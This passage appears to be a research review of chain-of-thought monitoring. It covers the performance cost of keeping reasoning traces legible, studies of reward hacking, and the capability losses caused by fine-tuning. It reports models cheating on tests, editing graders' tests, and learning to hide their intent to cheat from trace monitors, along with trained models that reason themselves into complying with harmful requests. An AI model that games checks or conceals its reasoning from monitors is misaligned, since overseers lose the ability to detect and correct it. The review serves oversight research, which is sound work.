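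Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.05 after each of the other 15. The average is about 0.097, so the estimate is $\log(0.8/0.097)$, or about 2.1. If the output were equally probable after all 16 traces, the estimate would be zero, because reading its own trace would not help predict it. Anwar and colleagues divide the estimate by the length of the output, multiply it by a constant and cap the result, so that it does not overwhelm the reward for the task.

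They tested the method on three tasks whose automatic checks could reward bad answers. The programming check used only two of three tests, the mathematics check accepted any negative number, and the check on statements translated into the formal language Lean 4 required only that they compile. In two of the conditions below, the models also earned a reward when a monitor found nothing suspicious in the trace. The table gives the percentage of answers that were actually correct, averaged over the end of training.

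| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Lean 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed check | 3.3 | 0.6 | 13.6 |
| Flawed check and monitor | 25.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Flawed check, monitor and mutual information | 71.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Correct check | 78.3 | 23.6 | 34.1 |

When the check was flawed, rewarding informative traces greatly improved real performance and made the traces more complete. Compared with the flawed check alone, the reward raised coverage from 0.81 to 2.60 in programming and from 0.98 to 2.47 in Lean 4, on a scale from 0 to 4. Legibility was close to 4 with or without the reward, so the traces produced without it were easy to read but left out most of the reasoning.

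Performance was 5 to 11 points lower than with the correct check. Only the gap in Lean 4 is clearly larger than the variation between training runs. The gaps also include the effects of the flawed check and the monitor, so they don't measure the effect of the new reward alone.

A cleaner test added the mutual-information reward to the correct check, without a monitor. The reward could still reduce accuracy in programming and mathematics, although careful tuning removed most of the loss. That tuning requires a reliable measure of real performance, which developers may not have when the automatic check is flawed.

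The method also produced longer traces than training on the correct check did, about 1.5 times as long in programming, 1.9 times in mathematics and 5.1 times in Lean 4. The monitorability tax includes extra compute as well as lost capability, so the method incurred it even where accuracy was maintained.

A model could easily earn the reward by copying its output into the trace. Complete copies appeared in 53% of the Lean 4 traces and in none of the traces from training on the correct check. Many of the copies seem to have been drafts, since the model sometimes revised them before answering. Removing the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by less than 2 points on every task, so copying does not explain the results.

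However, the monitor's 94% accuracy in mathematics after this training is little evidence that it detects bad answers. Only 1.3% of responses exploited the flaw, so a monitor that never flagged anything would have been almost 99% accurate.

In a follow-up study, *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a programming model that had learned to exploit the flawed tests without showing it in the trace. In a separate stage of training, they rewarded informative traces while limiting how much the model's output for a given trace could change. Monitoring and performance both improved. The monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%, and the share of correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The monitor still missed most of the remaining bad programs.

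In the same study, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning traces, which lowered their monitorability on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The extra stage recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings. Task performance on AIME and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, stayed level or improved, so the main drawback of better monitoring here was longer reasoning.

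### When the reward itself is wrong

The case for cheap monitorability is weakest when a model can earn its reward without reasoning about what it is really doing. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, studied this with three models and three tasks. In each task, they rewarded behaviour that contradicted the request:

- A model had to stay within a word limit but earned its reward by exceeding it.
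- A model had to judge pairs of responses that people had rated equal, but earned the most by favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude.
- A model had to write correct programs but earned its reward only when a program passed some tests and failed others.

For comparison, Yan and Hewitt trained a second copy of each model on the correct reward. Neither reward penalised the content of the trace, and training did not use a monitor. The models trained on the wrong reward misbehaved in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for those trained on the correct one, but a monitor reading their traces flagged only 18% of the misbehaving responses. The average g-mean² was 0.13, and no combination of model and task exceeded 0.31.

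The models mostly continued to discuss the request in their traces. A model might reason about staying within the word limit and then write three times as much. In some programming runs, the trace shrank to a short phrase with no information about the solution. A more capable monitor raised the average g-mean² by only 0.09, because many traces did not contain the information it needed.

These results show more clearly that monitorability was low after training than that it fell, since models that seldom misbehave give a monitor little to detect. They still reveal a gap in the three-way framework, which concerns rewards on the trace. Here the trace had no reward of its own but was still a poor guide to the output. Anwar and colleagues saw something similar in mathematics and Lean 4, where the flawed check alone was enough to make traces misleading.

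The finding is compatible with the argument about necessary reasoning. Exceeding a word limit or preferring one company's model takes no planning, so the model doesn't need to write about it. But many behaviours developers want to detect may take just as little planning.

Yan and Hewitt's remedy, reward description training, tries to make the trace state what the reward favours. It works without knowing in advance what is wrong with the reward:

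1. The developer trains the model once and saves sample outputs with their rewards.
2. Another language model compares outputs that earned different rewards and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours.
3. The developer keeps the description that most increases the original model's reward when it appears in the prompt.
4. Training starts again from the original model. Half of the responses to each question come from prompts that include the description, but the model learns to produce them without it.

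After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of the bad responses. The average g-mean² rose to 0.37, which is still low, partly because the monitor also flagged more responses that did not count as misbehaviour. Some of these false alarms came from the scoring, which did not count a program that failed every test as an exploit, even if the model openly planned in its trace to write a faulty program. Others were real mistakes by the monitor, especially when it assessed models that had been trained, with the correct reward, to rate tied responses equally.

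Only one combination of model and task got slightly worse. With GPT-OSS-120B on the word-limit task, g-mean² fell from 0.23 to 0.17, while the rate of misbehaviour fell from 100% to 45%. Across all models and tasks, misbehaviour fell only from 87% to 79%, so the method mainly makes a bad reward easier to notice. It also requires a second full run of reinforcement learning, which is a substantial expense for a developer training a large model.

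## The view that the cost should be accepted and paid

Even the remedies that preserve accuracy have drawbacks, such as a second training run or longer traces. Some researchers think developers should expect to give something up for oversight and should look for the safest way to do it. They recommend that no training reward depend on what the trace contains, even though developers then lose any improvement such a reward would have brought.

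Leaving the trace alone cannot cause performance drift, since it involves no extra training, but the developer forgoes the improvement that training would have brought. The argument for accepting this loss is that lost accuracy is easier to notice than a failed monitor. A developer can see lost accuracy on a benchmark and try to recover it. When a monitor stops working, the developer sees fewer alarms, which is also what a better-behaved model would produce.

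### The monitorability tax

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues called this loss of performance a "monitorability tax" in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Their reference for the term is a 2022 paper on training models to follow human instructions, which discusses an "alignment tax", the performance a model loses on other tasks when developers train it to behave as people want.

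Their first experiment measured the benefit of accepting the performance cost. They monitored one of OpenAI's frontier models during reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where it discovered two ways to pass tests without doing the work. Both spread to nearly every training environment. GPT-4o, a weaker model, acted as the monitor. It caught 60% of this cheating when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also read the reasoning trace, with little change in the share of flags that were correct.

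In the second experiment, Baker and colleagues told a less capable model not to edit the tests that graded it, but left it able to do so. They counted a response as cheating if the program passed only because of such edits. When they rewarded the model just for passing, cheating rose steadily, but a monitor that read only the trace eventually caught almost all of it. They then trained another copy, rewarding it only if the tests passed and the monitor found nothing suspicious in the trace.

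This second copy wrote more genuine solutions throughout training and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and by the end the monitor caught almost none of it, because the traces no longer showed its intention to cheat.

A developer might still prefer the first copy, as some invented figures show. If a model cheats in a share $h$ of its responses and the monitor catches a share $r$ of the cheating, then undetected cheating makes up $h(1-r)$ of all responses. A model that cheats 40% of the time under a monitor that catches 95% of the cheating leaves 2% of responses with undetected cheating. A model that cheats only 15% of the time under a monitor that catches 5% leaves about 14%, which is about seven times as much.

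The damage from training against the monitor took time to appear. Baker and colleagues also used the monitor as a filter, discarding each response it flagged and asking for another, up to 32 times. Early in training, the copy trained against the monitor solved more problems honestly under this filter than the ordinary copy did, and no more of its cheating got past the filter. About a quarter of the way into training, the amount of cheating that got past the filter began to climb quickly for the copy trained against the monitor, while it stayed low for the ordinary one.

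### What the developer gives up

The most direct loss is the extra genuine solutions. Baker and colleagues plot this gain but don't summarize it in one number. It appeared both early and late in training. A developer could in principle get this gain by stopping before the model begins to hide its intentions, but would need a reliable measure of cheating that does not depend on the trace. Baker and colleagues had one because they built tasks in which a program could detect the cheating. Most real tasks have no such check, and a developer who had one would have less need of the monitor.

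Leaving the trace untrained also means accepting its length. A penalty on long traces would save money and time, but shorter traces give a monitor less to read. Baker and colleagues had not yet seen this cause a problem and were watching for it.

A third incentive to train the trace is to make it fit to show users. A displayed trace must comply with the developer's usage policies, but a model might discuss dangerous details before deciding to refuse a request. Developers give up little by not training the trace for this purpose, because a second model can write a clean summary for users and leave the original unchanged.

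Midway through training, the ordinary copy often failed in 32 attempts to produce a single response that passed the filter. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of passing, all 32 would fail on about half of the problems. A developer can learn from an honest trace that the model is cheating, but still has to repair the environment or train again to get useful work from the model.

### How strictly to leave the trace alone

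*chain of thought monitoring*, OpenAI's summary of the study, recommended against strong optimisation of the trace and hoped that later research would find a way to do it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, arguing that developers should never train on the trace because even a very small amount of pressure is too much. Baker's results support a weaker claim, since the early pressure was only beneficial. It became dangerous after a turning point that the developer of an ordinary model could not detect.

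The results also come from a monitor that read only the trace. Baker and colleagues say that such simple cheating could escape detection only because the monitor did not check the model's actions, and that more complicated schemes may be much harder for a model to carry out without writing them down. They expect this protection to weaken as models improve.

The kind of reward matters too. Baker and colleagues punished suspicious content, so a model could earn the reward by revealing less in its trace. Rewarding informative traces instead encourages the model to reveal more. Anwar and colleagues tested this on models that they had first trained to write shorter traces. They compared the results with a baseline that gives up 1% of the token savings for each 1% of the lost monitorability recovered, so that the percentage recovered and the percentage of savings kept always add up to 100. Their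 results were generally better, with a sum of 136 on graduate-level science questions, although only 97 on AIME. If a developer has already shortened the traces, training the model again can therefore restore monitorability while keeping more of the token savings than going back to long traces would. These results don't show whether leaving the traces alone from the start would have been safer.

Nor does leaving the trace alone guarantee that it will be informative, as Yan and Hewitt's experiments with wrong rewards showed.

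### A smaller model that reasons for longer

A developer can also pay the tax without changing how it trains traces at all, by deploying a different model. OpenAI examined this option in its December 2025 study, which began by building a broad test of monitorability. The test has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, scored mainly with g-mean², and the evaluations are of three types:

- An intervention evaluation changes something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and asks whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed.
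- A process evaluation uses a task with few valid routes to a solution. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- An outcome-property evaluation uses a property of the output that the researchers can measure, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

Some evaluations cover ordinary work, while others cover bias, misconduct such as lying and cheating, or sycophancy, which is changing one's behaviour to please the user. OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models fairly monitorable, and more so when they reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, reading the trace was much more effective than reading only actions and outputs. The main exception to the good results was Scruples, a sycophancy test on which monitorability was very low.

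Two of OpenAI's frontier training runs gave some support to leaving the trace alone. On average, monitorability rose early in reinforcement learning and then changed little. But it fell on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, where traces became shorter during training. Two runs are also weak evidence about what would happen in much larger ones.

To study model size, OpenAI trained a family of models in which the largest used about a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) OpenAI then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. It ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability between models with the same average score on three capability tests (GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025 and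 Codeforces programming problems).

A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This is probably because a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A smaller model has to write more to reach the same score.

The size of the tax depends on what the developer would otherwise have done with the compute. All the figures in the following example are invented, and compute is estimated at two operations per parameter per token written.

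| Model | Tokens written | Operations | Capability | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (100 billion parameters) | 1,000 | $2 \times 10^{14}$ | 70% | 0.5 |
| Large | 4,000 | $8 \times 10^{14}$ | 74% | 0.6 |
| Small (10 billion parameters) | 40,000 | $8 \times 10^{14}$ | 70% | 0.8 |

A developer who replaces the first option with the small model keeps the same capability but pays four times as much for computation. If the developer was willing to spend that much anyway, the second option was also available, and choosing the small model over it gives up 4 points of capability for a gain of 0.2 in monitorability.

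OpenAI counts both costs as a monitorability tax. It marks the capability gap with arrows on a chart of monitorability against capability, and describes the trade as slightly reduced capability for far more monitorability. OpenAI interpolated the points on the chart between the effort levels it measured, so the gaps are approximate.

The study is also limited because OpenAI trained each model only once. The medium-sized model was noticeably out of line with the rest in monitorability, which may be an accident of its training run. The capability tests also resembled the training tasks, so a small model that matches a larger one on competition mathematics may do worse than the larger one on unfamiliar work. The true tax would then be larger.

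OpenAI also left waiting time out of the comparison. In the example, if the small model writes tokens three times as fast as the large one, its answer takes about 13 times as long as the large model's short response and more than three times as long as the large model's longer one. That delay might be acceptable for an overnight programming job but too long for a conversation.

Developers can limit the extra compute by asking a model follow-up questions only when they have reason for suspicion. After a response, OpenAI asked the model, for example, whether it had meaningfully used a hint it had been given, and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. Monitorability generally improved, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's reply to the question. OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question and calls the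 results preliminary.

Running the monitor also takes compute. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. That figure is for the whole monitoring system, which also inspects the model's internal activations and actions, and it doesn't include any capability given up to keep traces informative.

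### Giving up reasoning in activations

Having to reason in writing may limit a model. A standard language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, which produce numbers called activations. A model with 60 layers can perform at most 60 layer-steps in sequence before the result has to pass through a token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. A vector of 4,096 activations, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 65,536 bits, or about 4,000 times as many. The model could not use all of that capacity, but the difference suggests why a designer might want to feed the vector straight back into the model instead of a token. This method is called latent reasoning, and it produces reasoning that a monitor cannot read.

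The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to prefer, other things being equal, designs that need written reasoning for long sequences of steps, until interpretability methods, which study what a model's internal activations represent, offer as much insight. The Forum does not estimate how much capability or speed developers would lose by following this advice.

Results from models of the standard design suggest that the preference for reasoning in text lowers performance little on easy problems and could lower it more on hard ones. In experiments by Twist and colleagues, Qwen3-8B solved most school mathematics problems even when it left its reasoning trace empty, but Qwen3-32B did much worse at competition programming with its reasoning turned off. Ordinary activations therefore could not replace the text on hard problems. A model built and trained for latent reasoning might do better,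 and how much better determines the size of this part of the performance loss. Measuring it would take two models with the same training compute, one reasoning in text and the other in activations, tested on the same hard problems.

Some reasoning may move into activations even if the model's design doesn't change. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that training can transfer part of what a model does in its trace into a model that writes no trace. They also expect larger models to need less written reasoning to reach the same performance. A developer who accepts the cost of using a smaller model for monitorability does so partly to keep reasoning from moving out of the trace.

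The Forum's advice would no longer apply if monitors could read activations well enough. OpenAI already relies on activations to some extent. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes, which are small classifiers that check activations for warning signs. The later layers are a reviewing model, then investigating agents, and finally people. In January 2026, the Forum judged that interpretability did not yet match what a monitor can learn from the trace.

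### Why a developer might refuse to pay

Competition is the main practical objection. Suppose that paying the tax costs each of two developers $t$, and that each developer who pays gives both of them a safety benefit $b$, perhaps because accidents by either one harm the whole industry. If

$$b < t < 2b,$$

both do better when both pay, at $2b-t$ each, than when neither does, at zero. But a developer whose rival pays can keep its own $t$ and still receive $b$, which is more than $2b-t$. Each has a reason to leave the payment to the other.

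Competition is a weaker objection to small taxes, because some of the benefit goes only to the developer who accepts the tax. Baker's monitor revealed faults in the training environments, which OpenAI's staff then repaired. Without those repairs, the model would have kept learning to cheat instead of learning to program, so a company has good commercial reasons to accept a small tax for such monitoring. Competition becomes a problem when the tax exceeds these private gains, for instance if a rival's latent-reasoning model were much cheaper to run.

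Some developers currently apply training pressure to the reasoning trace. DeepSeek's harmlessness score for R1 covered the trace, and MiniMax trained its M1 model's traces heavily against a reward model, which M1 learned to exploit by writing longer traces. Several other developers of open models do not make clear whether their reward models are given the trace. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after its own tests had shown a decline in monitorability, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. These cases show that developers do not yet generally accept the tax, though they do not prove that competition was the reason.

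The usual reply is that developers should commit together, so that none accepts the performance loss alone. The Forum asks them to publish monitorability scores with their models and to weigh those scores when they choose algorithms, data and designs. It suggests, for example, that a developer might reject a change that slightly increases capability but makes traces much less legible. It also allows exceptions, such as process supervision, which rewards a model's intermediate steps and may be worth some loss of monitorability if it makes models safer in other ways.

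Such a commitment works only if each developer can see whether the others are keeping it. OpenAI has released datasets and code from its monitorability evaluations so that other companies can report comparable results, and has added results from the full set of evaluations to its published documentation for o3 and three versions of GPT-5. Some of the evaluations use private or restricted data, so outsiders cannot repeat all of them. Developers could also see from published scores that a rival's monitorability had declined, but not whether the rival had trained on the reasoning trace.

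### What OpenAI says it does

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of its own practice. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under one of its guidelines, automated graders, the models that score responses during training, should not have access to the reasoning trace. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. The guidelines describe what OpenAI considers good practice and apply only to reinforcement learning.

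Under this rule, the grader cannot see the trace, and Baker's first experiment suggests that it may therefore reward a good deal of cheating that the trace would have exposed. OpenAI can still use a separate monitor to find those cases and then fix the training environments. Baker and colleagues point out that even this puts slight pressure on the trace, because it removes only the opportunities to cheat that the monitor can see. They had found no evidence that this caused harm.

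Drori and colleagues found that rewards for the output can still affect the trace even when graders cannot see it.

The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning traces during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. This is what we would expect from Baker's early results if the accidental pressure was weak, and it is some evidence against Mowshowitz's claim that almost any pressure is too much.

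By November 2026, OpenAI was evaluating monitorability both during training and before deployment. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its safety requirements as a whole slow the release of models, so delay is now one of the drawbacks it accepts. Containment and alignment work also contribute to the delay, and OpenAI does not say how much of it is due to monitorability.

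Outsiders have begun to check some of these claims. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months. Apollo will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind such subversion. It plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

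## Is the loss a loss of ability?

A developer has little reason to accept a loss of performance that a short round of further training could reverse. Whether it can be reversed depends on what the first training did to the model. If that training destroyed some of the model's problem-solving ability, the developer would have to teach it again, and the loss would be hard to avoid. If it only made the model reason in a way it isn't good at, the ability is still there, and a little more training should restore it.

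A lower benchmark score can mean that a model has lost an ability or that it still has the ability but no longer uses it fully. Trying to restore the score with further training can show which. Qwen3-32B, for example, lost 18 points on olympiad problems after being trained to imitate GPT-5. If training on a few hundred ordinary conversations restored nearly all of those points, most of the ability must have survived, because so few conversations could hardly have taught the model olympiad mathematics.

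### Training on another model's chat answers

In May 2026, researchers published experiments on why off-model fine-tuning damages models. They used LoRA to train one model, the student, to reproduce answers that another model, the teacher, had written to everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. They tested many teacher-student pairs on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks.

Most students kept their scores on IFEval and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Some did much worse on MATH-500 and on olympiad problems, though the size of the loss varied greatly between pairs. An MMLU answer is a single token, whereas the mathematics problems usually need long reasoning. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder levels. Removing the few mathematics questions from Alpaca made no difference, so the losses did not come simply from copying bad mathematics.

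Qwen students got worse even when they imitated Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are stronger models, so the loss does not come only from students becoming as weak as their teachers. A line fitted across all the teacher-student pairs also predicted a substantial loss when the two were equally good. Weak teachers may still add to the loss, since the fit came mostly from Llama models, which are poor at mathematics and tended to harm the students that imitated them.

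De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They had several models rewrite the same responses, then trained a student model, Qwen3.5-4B, on each version. Rewrites by Anthropic's Sonnet-5 lowered the student's GPQA score, while rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B preserved it about as well as the student's own rewrites did. The rewriting model's similarity to the student seems to matter more than its strength.

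Another possibility is that the teacher's text was too surprising. The usual measure of surprise is perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

which is high when the student gives low probabilities to the $T$ tokens it has to learn. Perplexity was only weakly correlated with the loss. The researchers also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers that the teacher had generated. These had a higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less damage.

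This result limits the earlier argument that improbable tokens do harm because they cause the largest updates to the model, but it is compatible with the finding about confident conflicts. A teacher's phrasing can conflict with wording the model strongly favors, whereas a surprising number in an arbitrary list contradicts nothing the model had learned, because it had no strong prediction about which number would come next.

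The researchers also tested whether fine-tuning acts like random noise in the weights. They trained students on an equal mix of the students' own answers, labelled as mode A, and the teacher's answers, labelled as mode B. The students' mathematics got worse when the prompt contained the mode B label, but not when it contained the mode A label. Noise should have lowered performance in both modes, because the same weights produce the answers in each.

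The researchers favour the remaining explanation, that the student adopts a reasoning style it has little practice in. By style they mean habits such as how a model phrases and orders its steps, breaks up a problem and checks its work. Qwen models, for instance, usually set out their mathematics with headings and formal notation, but stopped after training on answers from Llama-8B, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning had made them good at reasoning in their own style but not in Llama's.

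Two further tests support this explanation. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B can answer with or without a reasoning trace. When the researchers trained them on a teacher's answers with reasoning turned off, then tested them with it on, their mathematics scores fell less. The training had not covered the traces they relied on for mathematics. In the other test, the researchers put ten of Llama-8B's answers in the prompt during training and removed them afterwards, so that the student could treat the teacher's style as a response to the prompt. This reduced the loss for some students but not others. Ten answers from a different model never prevented it.

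"Style" has to mean more than tone, though. Student models trained on their own answers in the voice of a pirate lost little or nothing in mathematics. The pirate vocabulary was unfamiliar, but the models had written the answers themselves and presumably kept their usual way of working through a problem. Supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's own corrected traces was similarly harmless in Yakovleva's experiment.

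### Attempts to bring the ability back

The strongest evidence for the style explanation is that a little training was usually enough to reverse the loss. Before the off-model training, the researchers saved each student's own answers to general chat prompts. Training the damaged student on a small number of these usually restored its original performance quickly, even though the answers were not about the benchmarks.

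The researchers also gave a damaged Qwen model the opening of a solution that Qwen had written before the training, and had it continue from there. Because an opening can give away part of the solution, they also gave Qwen openings to Llama models. As the openings got longer, the damaged Qwen model improved much faster than the Llama models did, which suggests that it was returning to a familiar way of working and not just using the hints.

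Repeated sampling is weaker evidence. The researchers let Qwen-30B attempt each olympiad problem up to 64 times, before and after training on Llama-8B's answers, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The gap between the two versions narrowed but did not fully close. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in $N$ attempts with probability

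$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Suppose training lowers $p$, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from 40% to 10%. The gap is 30 points with one attempt, about 18 with 16 and only 0.1 with 64. The gap would shrink this way whatever caused $p$ to fall, so the narrowing rules out only a complete loss of the ability. The part of the measured gap that remained at 64 attempts must come from problems that the trained model solves very rarely or never.

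Reinforcement learning with GRPO on olympiad problems often restored some performance, but not consistently. The researchers suspect that better settings would have restored more. A badly damaged model might also succeed too rarely for GRPO to improve it.

LoRA might make damage look more superficial than it is, because it leaves the original weights unchanged. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the Qwen students still recovered fully, but Llama-70B did not. It had also become worse at mathematics in both modes, and the researchers could not establish why. The evidence that the ability was intact is much weaker for this model.

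*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) tested recovery with thresholds fixed in advance. Sheikh trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 579 of its own correct mathematics solutions, about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions, once each. Both then solved about 95% of held-out problems. After twenty updates on everyday instructions, at three times the earlier learning rate, the second copy still solved 94.7% but the first solved 59.3%. Sheikh opened the reasoning block for both models, so the loss was not just a failure to start reasoning.

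Adding the word "Wait" whenever the damaged model stopped early recovered 41% of the extra accuracy it had lost. By Sheikh's criterion, such a small recovery meant the model had lost competence, but further training contradicted this. A single update on 32 correct solutions to new problems raised accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates closed 98% of the gap to the other copy. Twenty updates on chat responses closed the gap by the same amount, although the responses contained almost no mathematics and only showed the model how to open, carry out and close its reasoning. A prompt's failure to restore performance is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost an ability.

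A harsher second stage trained the models to give bare answers to short puzzles. The first copy's accuracy fell to 22.5%, and its median response was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for the second copy. "Wait" recovered only 6.5% of the extra loss, while the chat responses closed 97% of the gap. If Puerto's adapters lost accuracy in mathematics because they had learned to stop reasoning early, their loss might be just as easy to reverse.

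Sheikh's models were already good at competition mathematics before any of this training. To test a new skill, Sheikh taught them to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, which the base model managed only 0.2% of the time. The twenty updates on instructions then wiped out the skill, whether or not the model had learned it from repeated solutions. An ability a model has just acquired seems much more fragile than one it has had since pretraining. All of Sheikh's experiments used LoRA.

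### Losses that recover as training continues

A model can also regain its performance if it is trained longer on the new style instead of returning to its old one. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces written by Qwen3-32B, and tested them on other subjects during training. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics but had gained little in programming and science, and had become worse at following instructions. Many earlier studies stopped at about this point. Over eight passes, its scores on most benchmarks fell, recovered and then exceeded the base model's.

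The table gives percentage scores before training and after all eight passes. The last row is for the same problems with short, human-written solutions of mixed quality.

| Model and training data | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, long traces | 37.5 → 55.1 | 44.1 → 63.3 | 64.2 → 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, long traces | 29.1 → 31.0 | 39.7 → 48.5 | 54.8 → 56.6 |
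| InternLM2.5-20B, long traces | 17.6 → 26.0 | 20.9 → 41.4 | 51.1 → 46.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, short solutions | 37.5 → 20.4 | 44.1 → 38.4 | 64.2 → 52.8 |

The way the dip unfolded fits the style explanation. Responses were longest when performance was worst, and early in training the models often went back and forth over unproductive approaches. Later they reached correct answers with shorter traces and more checking. They seem to have learned to imitate long reasoning before they could use it. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, never got past this stage and gained little or nothing on any benchmark.

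However, this kind of recovery is weaker evidence about what survived. Eight passes through 20,480 examples is about 164,000 training examples, roughly a thousand times the 160 in Sheikh's five updates. That was enough to build new skills, so a high final score doesn't show that the old ones were intact during the dip. Ren and colleagues also started from base models, which had no established style of long reasoning to lose.

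Their result still raises doubt about whether the losses measured in studies of controllability are lasting. In Kwon's trial, which used fewer than a thousand examples, accuracy fell further as the number of examples grew. This could be the start of a temporary dip or lasting damage. Longer training might show which, but only with good data, since the models trained on short solutions of mixed quality recovered little or not at all.

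Longer training did not improve everything. The models trained on long traces complied more often with harmful requests. They reasoned themselves out of refusing, for instance by calling the request educational, in 67.3% of responses, compared with 6.3% for the base model. A developer who restores a model's benchmark scores would still need to check its other behaviour.

### Evidence from inside the model

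*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* (2025) looks for the loss in the model's activations. It compares the model's features, which are recurring activation patterns that researchers can often link to an idea or an operation, before and after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. The training repurposed features that both versions shared and suppressed others that only the original model had.

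To find out which change mattered, the study blocked training from altering each group of features in turn. The model failed to learn to reason only when the shared features were blocked, not when the features unique to the original model were. The suppression was therefore an unnecessary side effect, which supports the view that the loss comes from the training method. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* (2025) also found that training put an existing mechanism to a new use. Strengthening a pattern already present in Llama-3.1-8B made the version distilled from R1 backtrack more.

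The feature-level study and the off-model experiments conflict on which abilities suffer. The feature-level study reports that fine-tuning improved reasoning and severely degraded general performance, whereas the off-model students kept their general scores and lost long reasoning. The difference may come from the training data, which consisted of reasoning traces in one case and chat answers in the other. But an unfamiliar style of reasoning does not obviously explain a loss on tasks that need little reasoning. The suppression of a feature also does not show that the feature would be easy to restore.

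Some researchers do see a loss of ability. Rajani, Gema and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics problems with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. They concluded in *Scalpel vs. Hammer* that supervised fine-tuning replaces existing capabilities while GRPO amplifies them. GRPO brought only minor gains in mathematics but did less damage to performance in other areas. Lost ability could explain this difference, but a model stuck in a bad style would also do worse in those areas.

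Part of the loss may come from training with too high a learning rate. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the loss. Sheikh's repeatedly trained model lost 10 to 13 points more than the comparison model when the second stage used the ordinary learning rate, and 36 points more at three times that rate. These results do not settle whether the ability survived. Shenfeld and colleagues linked forgetting to large changes from the original model, but a model that has changed that much can still regain the ability with little further training.

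### A test on controllable models

None of these experiments trained a model to follow instructions about its reasoning, so applying their results to controllability is an inference. The losses look similar, though: imitating GPT-5 hurt Qwen3-32B mainly on hard problems, and the off-model students kept their MMLU scores but did worse on hard mathematics.

A controllable model has to depart from its usual way of reasoning whenever an instruction requires it. The two-mode experiment suggests that a model could keep its own style for ordinary prompts and use another on request, which would remove the performance drift. The compliance cost could remain, because the model would still be reasoning in an unfamiliar style when following the instruction. If Ren's results carry over, more practice in that style might reduce the compliance cost too.

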